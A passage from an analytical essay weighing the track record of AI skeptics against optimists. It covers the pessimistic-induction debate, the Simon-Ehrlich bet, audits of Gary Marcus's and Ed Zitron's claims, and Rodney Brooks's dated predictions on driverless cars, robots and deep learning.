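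The length of the list also depends on how predictions are counted. Six of the 44 entries are Elon Musk's, including his promise of a million robotaxis by 2020. When Keenable allowed one prediction per person, the list shrank to 29, and another version has 23. All of these versions omit predictions that came true on time, so they can't be used to calculate how often optimists are wrong.

Teachers also use such lists. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a course appendix by dmccreary, offers one to help students calibrate their expectations of current forecasts. A student who read only that list would probably learn to expect AI advances later than predicted, while one who read only Aschenbrenner's would learn to expect them earlier, even though both lists could be accurate.

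### The same argument about scientific theories

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about this kind of inference. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists later rejected, including the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory of heat as a fluid, and the theory that light travels through an ether. Laudan used the list mainly to attack the idea that a theory's success is a sign of its truth. Philosophers also draw a broader inference from it, called the pessimistic induction, that present successful theories will probably turn out to be false because past ones did. The track-record argument applies the same reasoning to skeptics' doubts.

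Moti Mizrahi objected in *The Pessimistic Induction: A Bad Argument Gone Too Far* (2013) that Laudan's examples are not a random sample, so they can't support a generalization about theories as a whole. A defender can reply that the sample doesn't have to be random if the aim is to refute a universal claim, since one successful but false theory is enough to show that success doesn't guarantee truth. Likewise, LeCun's mistake about the table is enough to show that a leading expert can be wrong about what a method will never do, which few people deny. But the track-record argument depends on how often skeptics are wrong, so Mizrahi's objection applies to it in full.

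P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender made a different objection in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004), arguing that both sides of the debate ignore base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases. Here, it is the share of theories considered by scientists that are true. If nearly all candidate theories are false, many successful ones will be false even when success is a good sign of truth.

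A skeptic can also be wrong most of the time and still be well worth listening to. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, of which AI will master 900 within ten years. A skeptic doubts that AI will master 260 of them, and is wrong about 180, or 69%. But AI fails to master 31% of the tasks the skeptic doubted and only 20 of the other 740, or less than 3%, so the doubts help predict which tasks AI won't master.

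A believer in rapid progress can correctly answer that AI will still probably master any given task on the skeptic's list. But that is because AI masters 90% of all the tasks, and a list of the skeptic's mistakes doesn't contain that figure. Magnus and Callender doubted that anyone could find the base rate for scientific theories in general, and recommended arguing about particular theories instead. Researchers have a better chance of finding a base rate for AI, because they can write down a set of tasks in advance and count how many AI masters. So the objection defeats an argument from remembered cases but not one from a complete record.

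Another trap is that a few fields can account for most of the turnover in scientific theories, as Marc Lange pointed out in *Baseball, Pessimistic Inductions and the Turnover Fallacy* (2002). Suppose nine fields have each kept one theory for a century, while a tenth has discarded 20 theories and is on its twenty-first. Scientists have then rejected 20 of the 30 theories they ever held, but nine of the ten current theories belong to fields that have rejected none.

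The pessimist can avoid this problem by counting dates instead of theories. If most of the theories that scientists held at most past dates were later rejected, a few fields with frequent turnover can't be the explanation. But showing this takes much more historical work than listing rejected theories. The equivalent for AI would be to take every doubt that skeptics held on, say, January 1, 2020, and count how many had been proved wrong five years later.

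Lange's objection applies well here because Aschenbrenner's cases all concern what language models can answer in text. Alexander's cycle of criticism and correction can produce failed doubts in this one area every year, but these failures are weak evidence about robotics, for example. The optimists' failed predictions also cluster, with Keenable finding repeated near-term misses on self-driving cars, AGI, coding, AI agents and job losses. A dozen missed robotaxi deadlines would not be a dozen independent reasons to doubt progress in mathematics.

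### The wager between Simon and Ehrlich

People sometimes argue from one remembered failure, a habit Scott Alexander has criticized in an essay about AI risk. The best-known example is probably a 1980 bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought a growing population would soon exhaust the planet's resources, and the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would prevent shortages. Ehrlich chose the metals chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that they put $200 on each and agreed that Ehrlich would win if the total price, after inflation, was higher in September 1990. All five got cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

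Ehrlich made his prediction publicly, with a date attached, and it failed by terms he had accepted. According to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026), people have often cited this failure to argue that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers. That conclusion follows only if the result depended mostly on who was right about scarcity. Later researchers tested this by running the same bet over other years.

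*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) used prices from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 possible ten-year bets and 59.5% of the 25-year bets. The decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. These percentages are less precise than they look, because a bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one starting in 1951, and the data contain only about ten separate decades. An earlier study that the paper cites looked at ten decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won in five.

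The winner also depends on how one measures price. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* compared metal prices with blue-collar pay instead of general inflation, and found that Simon would have won 54.2% of ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019. The original contract was void if the United States was at war when the bet ended. With war years removed, Simon's share rose to 69.9%. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) concluded that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his metals carefully.

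This suggests that the result of a single ten-year bet was close to a coin toss, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about scarcity. Our World in Data found that each man would have won about half the time, but sided with Simon on the larger question because inflation-adjusted prices have changed little since 1900 while annual copper production has grown 40-fold. These long-run data support Simon much better than the bet he won. However, Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices show how scarce resources are relative to one another, not in absolute terms.

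When someone declines a bet, there is no winner or loser for people to remember. Ehrlich later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that Ehrlich and a colleague expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including atmospheric carbon dioxide and average temperatures. Simon declined because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare. His objection was reasonable, but he would certainly have lost on at least carbon dioxide, and that loss is missing from the record because he didn't take the bet.

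Meadows recounts that another environmental pessimist, the climate scientist James Hansen, won a bet within months of Ehrlich's defeat. Hansen had bet $100 against Ellsaesser, a skeptic of global warming, and collected when 1990 was the warmest year in all three temperature records they were using. Far fewer people have heard of this bet than of Ehrlich's. Ellsaesser paid, but said that Hansen had "lucked out" and did not change his mind.

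## What full audits of two skeptics found

The obvious way to correct a selective list is to score everything a skeptic has said. Two people tried something close to this in 2026. One scored Marcus and found him more right than wrong. The other scored Ed Zitron, a writer and publicist who is among the most widely cited critics of the AI industry, and found him wrong about nearly everything. The results differ less than they seem to, because the first auditor counted every claim he could test, including descriptions of AI's current mistakes, while the second counted only forecasts.

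### Two thousand claims by Marcus

The larger audit is Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. Goldblatt used language models to extract every testable claim, 2,218 in all, from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. The models then rated each claim against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Marcus did best on claims about specific technical faults.

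Goldblatt gave some of the figures in a discussion on frontpage, a site that republishes the programmers' forum Hacker News. Of 120 claims about hallucinations (false statements that language models present as fact), 57% were rated as supported. Of 63 claims about an AI bubble, 41% were rated as contradicted. He added that the evidence most strongly contradicted Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus kept making more of them as the contradictions accumulated.

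Because the results are this uneven, the overall score depends heavily on how often Marcus wrote about each subject. A skeptic can raise the score by repeating one correct complaint every week, without forecasting any better. The tally also gives a trivial claim the same weight as a correct forecast about the future of the industry. One commenter who looked through the supported claims found many that were vague, obvious or mere opinion, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand."

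The judging is also weak. Anthropic's model Claude scored the 2,218 claims using its own judgement and recorded no reasons or sources. As a cross-check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' published documents, which are unlikely to confirm harsh criticism of those companies. No human checked the verdicts. When a commenter asked why Claude had accepted that Tesla's names for its driving software mislead customers and may cause deaths, Goldblatt said good evidence existed but conceded that the dataset contained none of it. He called the result closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

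Marcus regularly criticizes the companies that built both models. If that biased the models against him, his good score on technical faults is more credible and his bad score on the bubble claims is less credible. Goldblatt said the two models agreed about the bubble claims, but they could share a bias.

Models' verdicts can also be erratic. Five leading models gave differing verdicts on 67% of 1,000 claims submitted by users, according to *Five frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of 1k real-world fact-check claims*. Some of those differences may be small, since the models had to choose from a scale that separated "true" from "mostly true" and had no way to indicate confidence.

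A human check need not take much work. If several people independently judged 100 random claims, they could usually estimate the true share of supported claims to within about ten percentage points and see how often Claude's verdicts differed from theirs.

### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

Forecasts are a better test of foresight than descriptions, and Marcus has published lists of forecasts with deadlines. His admirers remember his warnings as successes. The blurb for an episode of the podcast Keen On America calls them "eerily accurate" and describes 2025 as a year Marcus had scripted in advance. Marcus claimed that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were right, and he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, to critique them.

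Habryka wrote out an opposite for each prediction and asked which of the two better described what had happened. This is a useful discipline for vague forecasts. "Modest adoption" can seem to fit almost any year until one has to say what immodest adoption would look like. He scored each item from 0 to 1:

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score |
| --- | --- |
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 |
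| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) for anyone | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **3.25 out of 7** |

Habryka thought a total of 4 was also defensible, and perhaps 5 at a stretch.

The second item caused the most argument. Habryka thought its opposite, that 2024 did bring a massive advance, was plainly true. That year OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In December it published test results for a stronger one, o3. Marcus replied that nearly everyone had expected GPT-5, that he had taken a risk by saying it would not come, and that he deserved credit for naming an explicit standard.

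He had a point about the expectations. In January 2024 forecasters on a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before the end of the year at 76%, and it didn't arrive. But Marcus's main claim was that there would be no massive advance, and he mentioned GPT-5 only in brackets. Judging the prediction by whether GPT-5 arrived would also have given a different result if OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5", even though the technology would have been the same. Half credit seems fair and would bring the total to 3.75. Even full credit would bring it only to 4.25.

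One problem with Habryka's method is that it penalizes precise predictions. The opposite of Marcus's "7–10 models" is any other number. Habryka counted more than 20 such models, so Marcus would have received full credit if he had predicted "at least seven". Marcus objected that there were only about two when he made the forecast, and that people were surprised by how many he expected.

Habryka took the opposite of the corporate adoption prediction to be that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history, which leaves out a wide middle. He thought adoption had been among the fastest ever, but Marcus and several others objected that companies could try out AI without adopting it lasting­ly. On profits, Habryka counted the chipmaker Nvidia's, while Marcus had meant those of the companies that build AI models.

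Marcus called the whole exercise uncharitable and asked for an assessment of his predictions going back to his 1998 work on how neural networks fail when new data differ from their training data. Goldblatt's dataset doesn't provide that either, because it begins in 2022.

### Zitron's forecasts

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer and blogger Dan Luu started from a list of Zitron's failed predictions, collected by a Reddit user who favoured rapid AI progress. Luu wondered whether the selection was biased. The list included a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. In the original post, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

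For his review, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the linked posts. ChatGPT had misread some posts, mostly to Zitron's disadvantage, and Luu corrected for this. He scored only predictions that had come due. He left out those that nothing could refute and those almost certain to come true, including the one about OpenAI, which was known to be spending more than it earned.

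He concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything". Zitron had written that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that someone should have been fired over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also thought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. In 2024, Zitron argued that hallucinations were already as rare as they would ever get.

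Luu examined one case in detail. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that it, Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. The prediction failed. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. For Google's parent company the figures were 14%, 15% and 23%, and for Microsoft 15%, 17% and 18%. Zitron's reasoning was also poor, because his evidence about Meta was one outside firm's estimate that Facebook's monthly users had fallen, when most other estimates were rising.

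Luu reviewed only a sample of Zitron's forecasts. ChatGPT may well have found the most discussed ones, which would bring back some of the selection effect that Luu wanted to avoid. He scored the forecasts alone, with open contempt for the material, and expected his post to contain several errors. A reader had already caught one, about whether an unclear prediction referred to GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Still, the errors would have to be very large for Zitron's record to be good.

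In an earlier review, Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge good marks for his predictions. He has also been just as hard on optimists as on skeptics. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions were accurate, but Luu checked the same predictions in 2022 and found that 7% were accurate. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011.

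Zitron has since become harder to score. Luu quotes him as deciding that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* notes that the failures Luu documents run up to November 2025, and that most of the predictions after that are open-ended or not yet due. It also quotes Zitron's newer estimate that language models are probably a $30-billion-a-year industry after removing "all of the insane financialization". simianwords, a Hacker News commenter who collects Zitron's mistakes, puts Anthropic's revenue alone at $40 billion a year. But Zitron could answer that much of this is financialization, and nobody can check his estimate unless he explains how to subtract it.

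### Faults, ceilings and business failures

Marcus and Zitron both describe present faults in AI and forecast that its abilities will hit a ceiling and that the companies selling it will fail. Most of Marcus's successes are descriptions of faults, which anyone can check by trying the product. These descriptions become forecasts only if the skeptic adds that the fault will last. Marcus did make a one-year forecast that hallucinations would persist, and Habryka gave him full marks for it. Such successes are useful to anyone who has to rely on a chatbot, but they are little help in predicting where the technology is heading.

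Both men's forecasts of a ceiling did badly. In the summer of 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* sets this line beside his more recent work. simianwords quotes his technical reason, which was that he saw no signs that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, could do significantly more than it already did. The first reasoning models came out that year. One of his defenders replied that AI had improved only linearly on benchmarks, as Zitron had said it would. But two years of steady improvement would be surprising from a technology that had peaked.

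The track-record argument is about forecasts of this kind, and for these the audits support its second premise, that the doubts soon proved wrong. But the audits cover only two men, both known for bold claims.

Forecasts of business failure are separate from forecasts about what the technology can do. Many internet companies went bankrupt after 2000 while the internet kept growing. Luu makes a similar point about AI, arguing that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless and other people got rich from AI, existing models would still bring a good deal of change. That is right about existing models but less clearly right about future ones, because Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on companies spending far more on computing every year, and a crash would make that money hard to raise. A skeptic could therefore be wrong about what deep learning can do and still be right that AGI will come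 later than Aschenbrenner expects.

### Has the bubble burst?

Goldblatt used models to judge the bubble claims in March 2026. On November 5, 2026, Marcus wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he wrote that the markets had dropped $2.5 trillion.

Marcus had made such an announcement before. His *Sitemap* for 2023 includes a post with five reasons why OpenAI was probably never really worth $86 billion. Philip Rubin's *AI Reading List* includes a Marcus post from December 26, 2025, titled "The AI bubble is all over now, baby blue". If the bubble "finally" popped in November 2026, it was not over in December 2025, though the title plays on a Bob Dylan song and perhaps shouldn't be taken too literally. Zitron asked in March 2024 whether AI had reached its peak, and in April 2026 he was writing that the bubble was beginning to unwind.

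The November fall affects bubble claims in different ways. A forecast that prices would crash by the end of 2025 failed, and a later crash wouldn't change that. A forecast that they would crash at some point had not failed as of March 2026, so a model that marked it as contradicted was wrong. The claim that OpenAI was never worth $86 billion depends on what the company eventually earns, not on share prices, because investors can overpay for years.

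It is also too early to mark the undated forecasts as correct. One very bad day is not enough to count as a collapse, and Marcus wrote only that the bubble "may" have popped. To settle the matter, the two sides would need to agree on a test beforehand, such as whether a named set of AI shares is still below half its peak price a year later.

Marcus knows that timing is the hard part. He told Fortune (2025) that he thinks every day about John Maynard Keynes's remark on how long markets can stay irrational. That uncertainty is a good reason not to name a date, but a warning without a date is less useful. If a share triples in price and then loses half its value, an investor who sold at the first warning would have done better to ignore it.

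### Weighing small successes against a large failure

The verdicts so far leave open whether Marcus's many correct claims about faults make up for his mistake about the ceiling. One way to answer this is to compare his probabilities with those other people gave at the time.

Suppose a skeptic is 99% sure that chatbots will still hallucinate in a year, when most people are 95% sure, and she turns out to be right. She gave the true outcome about 1.04 times the probability that others did (0.99/0.95). Suppose she is also 90% sure that the year will bring no major advance, when others are 50% sure, and a major advance comes. She gave that outcome a 10% chance, a fifth of what others gave it. Her overall standing against the others is the product of these ratios, so she would need about 39 successes like the first to cancel the one failure. Those successes would have to be separate, because 39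 posts that make the same point about hallucinations should count as roughly one.

Scoring rules that average predictions can hide this. The Brier score, which Luu discusses, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A single failure at 99% confidence scores 0.98, which is terrible. But if the forecaster also makes 99 near-certain predictions at 99% and they all come true, the average drops to about 0.01, which looks excellent. This is why Luu threw out predictions that were almost bound to come true.

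Correct claims can also be used to argue for a wrong conclusion. In the discussion of Goldblatt's data, one commenter proposed linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false one. That would take a lot of work, but it would come closer to what readers want to know. Many enthusiasts agree with Marcus that language models hallucinate but disagree with him about what follows from it.

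One case can rightly outweigh all the others. Econlib's *99 lead balloons* describes a hypothetical critic who calls 100 speculative investments bubbles and is right about 99 of them, while the last rises a thousandfold. A dollar in each would have turned $100 into at least $1,000, so the critic's advice was bad despite being right 99% of the time. The same arithmetic can favour a skeptic. Warnings of a crash that prove wrong for several years may still have been worth heeding if the crash eventually costs investors more than they gained by staying invested.

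## Skeptical predictions that held up

A skeptical prediction has held up if it was true for the whole period it covered, whatever happened afterwards. Doubts about Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion held up, even though Deep Blue later beat Kasparov.

Most of the famous skeptics gave no dates, so few of their doubts can pass this test. The best exception is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

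### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks (2018) wrote in *My Dated Predictions* that people tend to underestimate how long new technologies take to spread after the first demonstrations. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every January until 2050.

He used three labels. NET 2028 ("no earlier than") means that something will not happen before 2028, so it is a skeptical prediction that can be checked by a set date. BY 2020 means that it will happen by 2020, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together give a window.

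A skeptical prediction can hold up just because nobody tried to build the thing in question. Brooks predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no profitable garage where cars park themselves would open before 2023. Neither happened, but nobody was working on them, and Brooks (2022) asked whether he deserved the credit.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. That July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more before their dates arrived, leaving 19 open, none due before 2030.

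Here are some of the predictions most relevant to AI. The verdicts in the last column are based on the predictions' original wording and are sometimes harsher than Brooks's own.

| Prediction from January 2018 | Brooks's verdict | By the original wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: not before 2028 | Right, called early | Almost certainly right |
| Robots in use that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door: not before 2028 | Right, called early | Almost certainly right |
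| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks: not before 2028 | Right, called early | Almost certainly right |
| A driverless taxi service in one major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off: not before 2032 | Not a miss, because people help the cars remotely | Arguably wrong by eight years |
| The popular press reports that the deep-learning era is over: by 2020 | Right | Wrong |
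| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning: between 2023 and 2027 | Right | Not yet met |
| Investors realize that they need more than deep learning: not before 2021 | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |

Scott Alexander made a mistake by declaring the result of his image bet too early, but the margins here are wider. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, served five US cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to refute the prediction about 50 cities.

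Brooks did much worse on deep learning itself. In January 2020 he wrote that reporters were not quite ready to say that its era was over. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) marked the prediction as correct, citing a headline in *The Economist*, "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". Keenable was right to list this prediction as a miss, because a story about a technology's limits is not a declaration that its era is over.

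Brooks also graded himself generously on his prediction about the next big thing in AI. In January 2022 he noted that all the candidates so far, including transformers, were derivatives of deep learning, and wrote that if nothing else appeared he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". Two years later he counted large language models as fulfilling the prediction, although they are transformers and he himself describes them as built on deep networks. He did correctly predict that the key paper had already been published, since the one that introduced transformers came out in June 2017.

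The one miss he freely admitted in 2021 was about investors. He had thought they would not see through the hype before 2021, but many did. He blamed the mistake on his frustration with them.

Some of his worst judgements were not on the list. In the 2021 scorecard he compared GPT-3 to a ouija board, wrote that "there is really nothing there", and said that its rants would keep it out of any serious product. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on a successor to GPT-3, appeared less than two years later. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner" (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). Two years later he wrote that popular hype about AI was at its peak.

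Brooks would therefore score lower in an audit of everything he has said, like Goldblatt's audit of Marcus, than he does on his own scorecard. He also chose which predictions to include. He nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then trading at about $13,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency. That was sensible, but it means his record is evidence of his judgement only in fields he knows.

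His five new predictions, for the decade to 2036, will be harder to score. One is that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands, though he adds that it may improve markedly.

### Driverless cars

In 2018, Brooks had a better sense of how self-driving cars would progress than many of the people building them. For years he has shown a slide of 20 forecasts that industry executives had made by early 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 had come due, and by his reckoning none of the 20 had come true, even late. When Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020, Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one that was on the road at the end of that year, and there were none.

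Waymo did, however, open a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. By 2024 people could hail its cars in San Francisco, and by August 2026 it had a licence to run about 4,000 of them there, according to *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026). General Motors suspended the service of Waymo's early rival, Cruise, in 2023 after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, and shut it down in December 2024.

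Skeptics were right that driverless cars would not be common by about 2020. They were also right to doubt the product that many people had in mind, a family car that needs no driver. Driverless taxis are more limited, and they arrived later and more slowly than promised.

Whether robotaxis count as driverless depends on the definition, and so does the outcome of Brooks's 2032 prediction. Waymo's remote staff do not steer the cars, but they give advice when one is stuck, such as telling it to go around a parked truck. The companies do not publicize how often this happens, but Brooks (2025) cited reports of once every mile or two.

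This help matters in practice. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. That day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked busy intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

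Brooks held this objection well before Waymo's public service in San Francisco, so he did not invent it to save his prediction. In January 2019, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". Giving a car advice is arguably not operating it, though, and he has since been inconsistent. In July 2026, he agreed to count Waymo-style services towards his 50-city prediction because "the world has changed out from under me". This did not change the result, since Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities. If he applied the same standard to his 2032 prediction, he would probably have to record a miss of eight years. He could still argue that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

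Brooks was probably right about how slowly the taxis would spread and too pessimistic about when the first good service would appear.

### Radiologists

Hinton predicted in 2016 that deep learning would overtake radiologists within five years. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that it still had not. He added that the need for radiologists was greater than ever, and that they used deep learning to spot things they would otherwise miss.

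He offered no measurements of whether radiologists or software read scans better, so his verdict on that part is only an expert's opinion. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is easier to judge. Training takes years, and people who began in 2016 were entering the profession at about the time Hinton expected software to surpass them. If hospitals still needed them in 2025, following his advice was a mistake, even if some program could by then beat a radiologist on a test set. Brooks thinks radiologists also reason about the causes of unusual findings, which a program that labels images does not do.

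Brooks tells a similar story about IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM said that an assistant for physicians might be available in as little as 18 months. When doctors asked Brooks what would become of medicine, he says he told them it would stay much the same. He seems to have been right, but his written predictions are better evidence, because he was recalling this one years later and hindsight may have made it sound more accurate than it was.

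### Chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized Simon's chess forecast in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He pointed out that the deadline was only two years away and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus. But it still played far below the level of a world champion, so Simon's forecast had not come true by its deadline.

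Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's date, but his reason was wrong. He argued that good players see at a glance which parts of the board matter, and that programs would stall because they had to work through possible moves one by one. Deep Blue won by examining up to about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may well have described human players correctly, but he wrongly thought a machine had to play as they do.

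Hubert Dreyfus can appear both on Keenable's list of failed predictions and in an account of doubts that held up, because he seems foolish to people who remember only that the chess program Mac Hack beat him, and prescient to people who remember only that Herbert Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion passed unmet.

### Were skeptics right about useful work?

In 2025 two people argued online about whether the skeptics' record is so bad. One, an optimist, wrote that arguments against rapid progress had tended to age badly, and admitted losing several bets by underestimating AI. One of those bets was that no AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, before 2027. The optimist lost it 20 months before the deadline. The Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) resolved even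 earlier, with a date of February 3, 2025.

The skeptic conceded that doubters had been wrong about games and narrow tests. But the skeptic thought they had been right, and the optimists badly wrong, about claims that AI would soon do something practical and valuable, such as driving cars or replacing workers on assembly lines. The skeptic's examples were Cruise, which had closed, and Tesla, Vicarious and Rethink Robotics, which had tried to automate factory work and failed. The optimist replied that AI coding tools were already useful. The skeptic wanted economic data, and had heard from other programmers that the tools saved them about as much time as copying code from a website.

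The skeptic was right about the dates for self-driving cars, but the claim that nothing useful has come of them no longer holds. Brooks cites August 2025 estimates totaling about 1,800 Waymo cars in five cities, and puts the company's annual revenue at about $350 million. Whether Waymo can make a profit is less clear, and Brooks expects that to depend on how often people have to intervene.

The factory examples are weaker evidence for the skeptic than they look. Rethink Robotics, Brooks's own company, delivered thousands of robots to factories between 2012 and 2018. One of them, in Oregon, ran for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous work, before it was shut down in late 2025. The company failed as a business, but some of its robots did their jobs. Suction grippers have also become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, in laboratories and in commercial use. The skeptic's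 broader point still holds, since Brooks has seen only very slow progress in robot hands with fingers, and most assembly work requires hands.

The skeptic's claim is now out of date for coding. Brooks, who is hard to impress, wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had made "real progress" in a narrow but important field. Six months later, the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had translated a software project of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. This saved far more work than copying code from a website could.

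The skeptic rightly pointed out that a company can earn a lot of revenue without automating anybody's work, as video game companies do. A better test of automation is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

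Someone who said in October 2025 that AI could do hardly any paid freelance work was right, but would have been wrong to say it a little over a year later. More than half the projects in the index still fall below a professional's standard. A client who can't tell which ones those are has to check them all, so Marcus's complaint about reliability has some merit. The index also covers only work that people can deliver by computer.

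The skeptic asked for economic data, and AI's effect is still hard to see in national figures. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". That fits the skeptic's view, but it would also fit if AI were useful and most businesses had only begun to adopt it.

### A lasting barrier or a delay?

The doubts that held up were mostly about machines working in streets, homes and hospitals, and most of them had dates. Having a deadline may matter as much as the subject does. The doubt about Simon's ten-year chess forecast held for the full ten years, even though chess requires no physical skill, so skeptics have not been right only about the physical world.

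These cases were chosen because the doubts held up, so they are a selection, just as Aschenbrenner's are. Brooks's list is better evidence because he fixed it in advance, but he is one forecaster, and few people would have heard of his scorecard if it had gone badly.

Still, there are good reasons to expect slower progress in physical work, including the difficulty of collecting data. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that self-driving took so long partly because developers need field trials to collect the data for training the next version of the software. Developers can test a coding program thousands of times overnight, but they have to test how a taxi handles an overturned trailer on a real road, or at least in a convincing simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor have also stressed how much domains differ.

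Brooks's explanation is that people confuse four processes that run at different speeds. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can appear within months. Wide use then takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. In 2026 Waymo's taxis were still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

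Chatbots such as Gemini, which gained its 750 million users within a few years, seem to have spread faster than the figure for software implies. Brooks could answer that chatting with a program is much easier than rebuilding a business around it. His own example is a business, Microsoft, which adopted the free operating system Linux only in 2012, although Linux appeared in 1991.

One of Brooks's readers asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to 10 years with generative AI. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his earlier examples. His reply is the track-record argument in reverse, and it has the same weakness. It relies on past mistakes to answer a question that requires measuring how fast businesses are adopting AI now.

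Brooks mostly predicts delay. He expects dexterous robot hands between 2030 and 2040, and a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. Only five of his 19 open predictions are "not in my lifetime", and even those extend only to 2050. Robots still can't lift elderly people out of bed, and he partly blames governments and other funders for neglecting the basic research, a problem that more money could fix.

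Success in chess was delayed, not prevented, and the same seems true of driverless taxis. It is less clear whether the taxis will ever operate without remote help. If the distance a car travels between calls for help keeps growing as Waymo expands, the need for remote staff is probably temporary, but if it levels off, Brooks may have identified a more lasting limit. One year's figure isn't enough to show which is happening.

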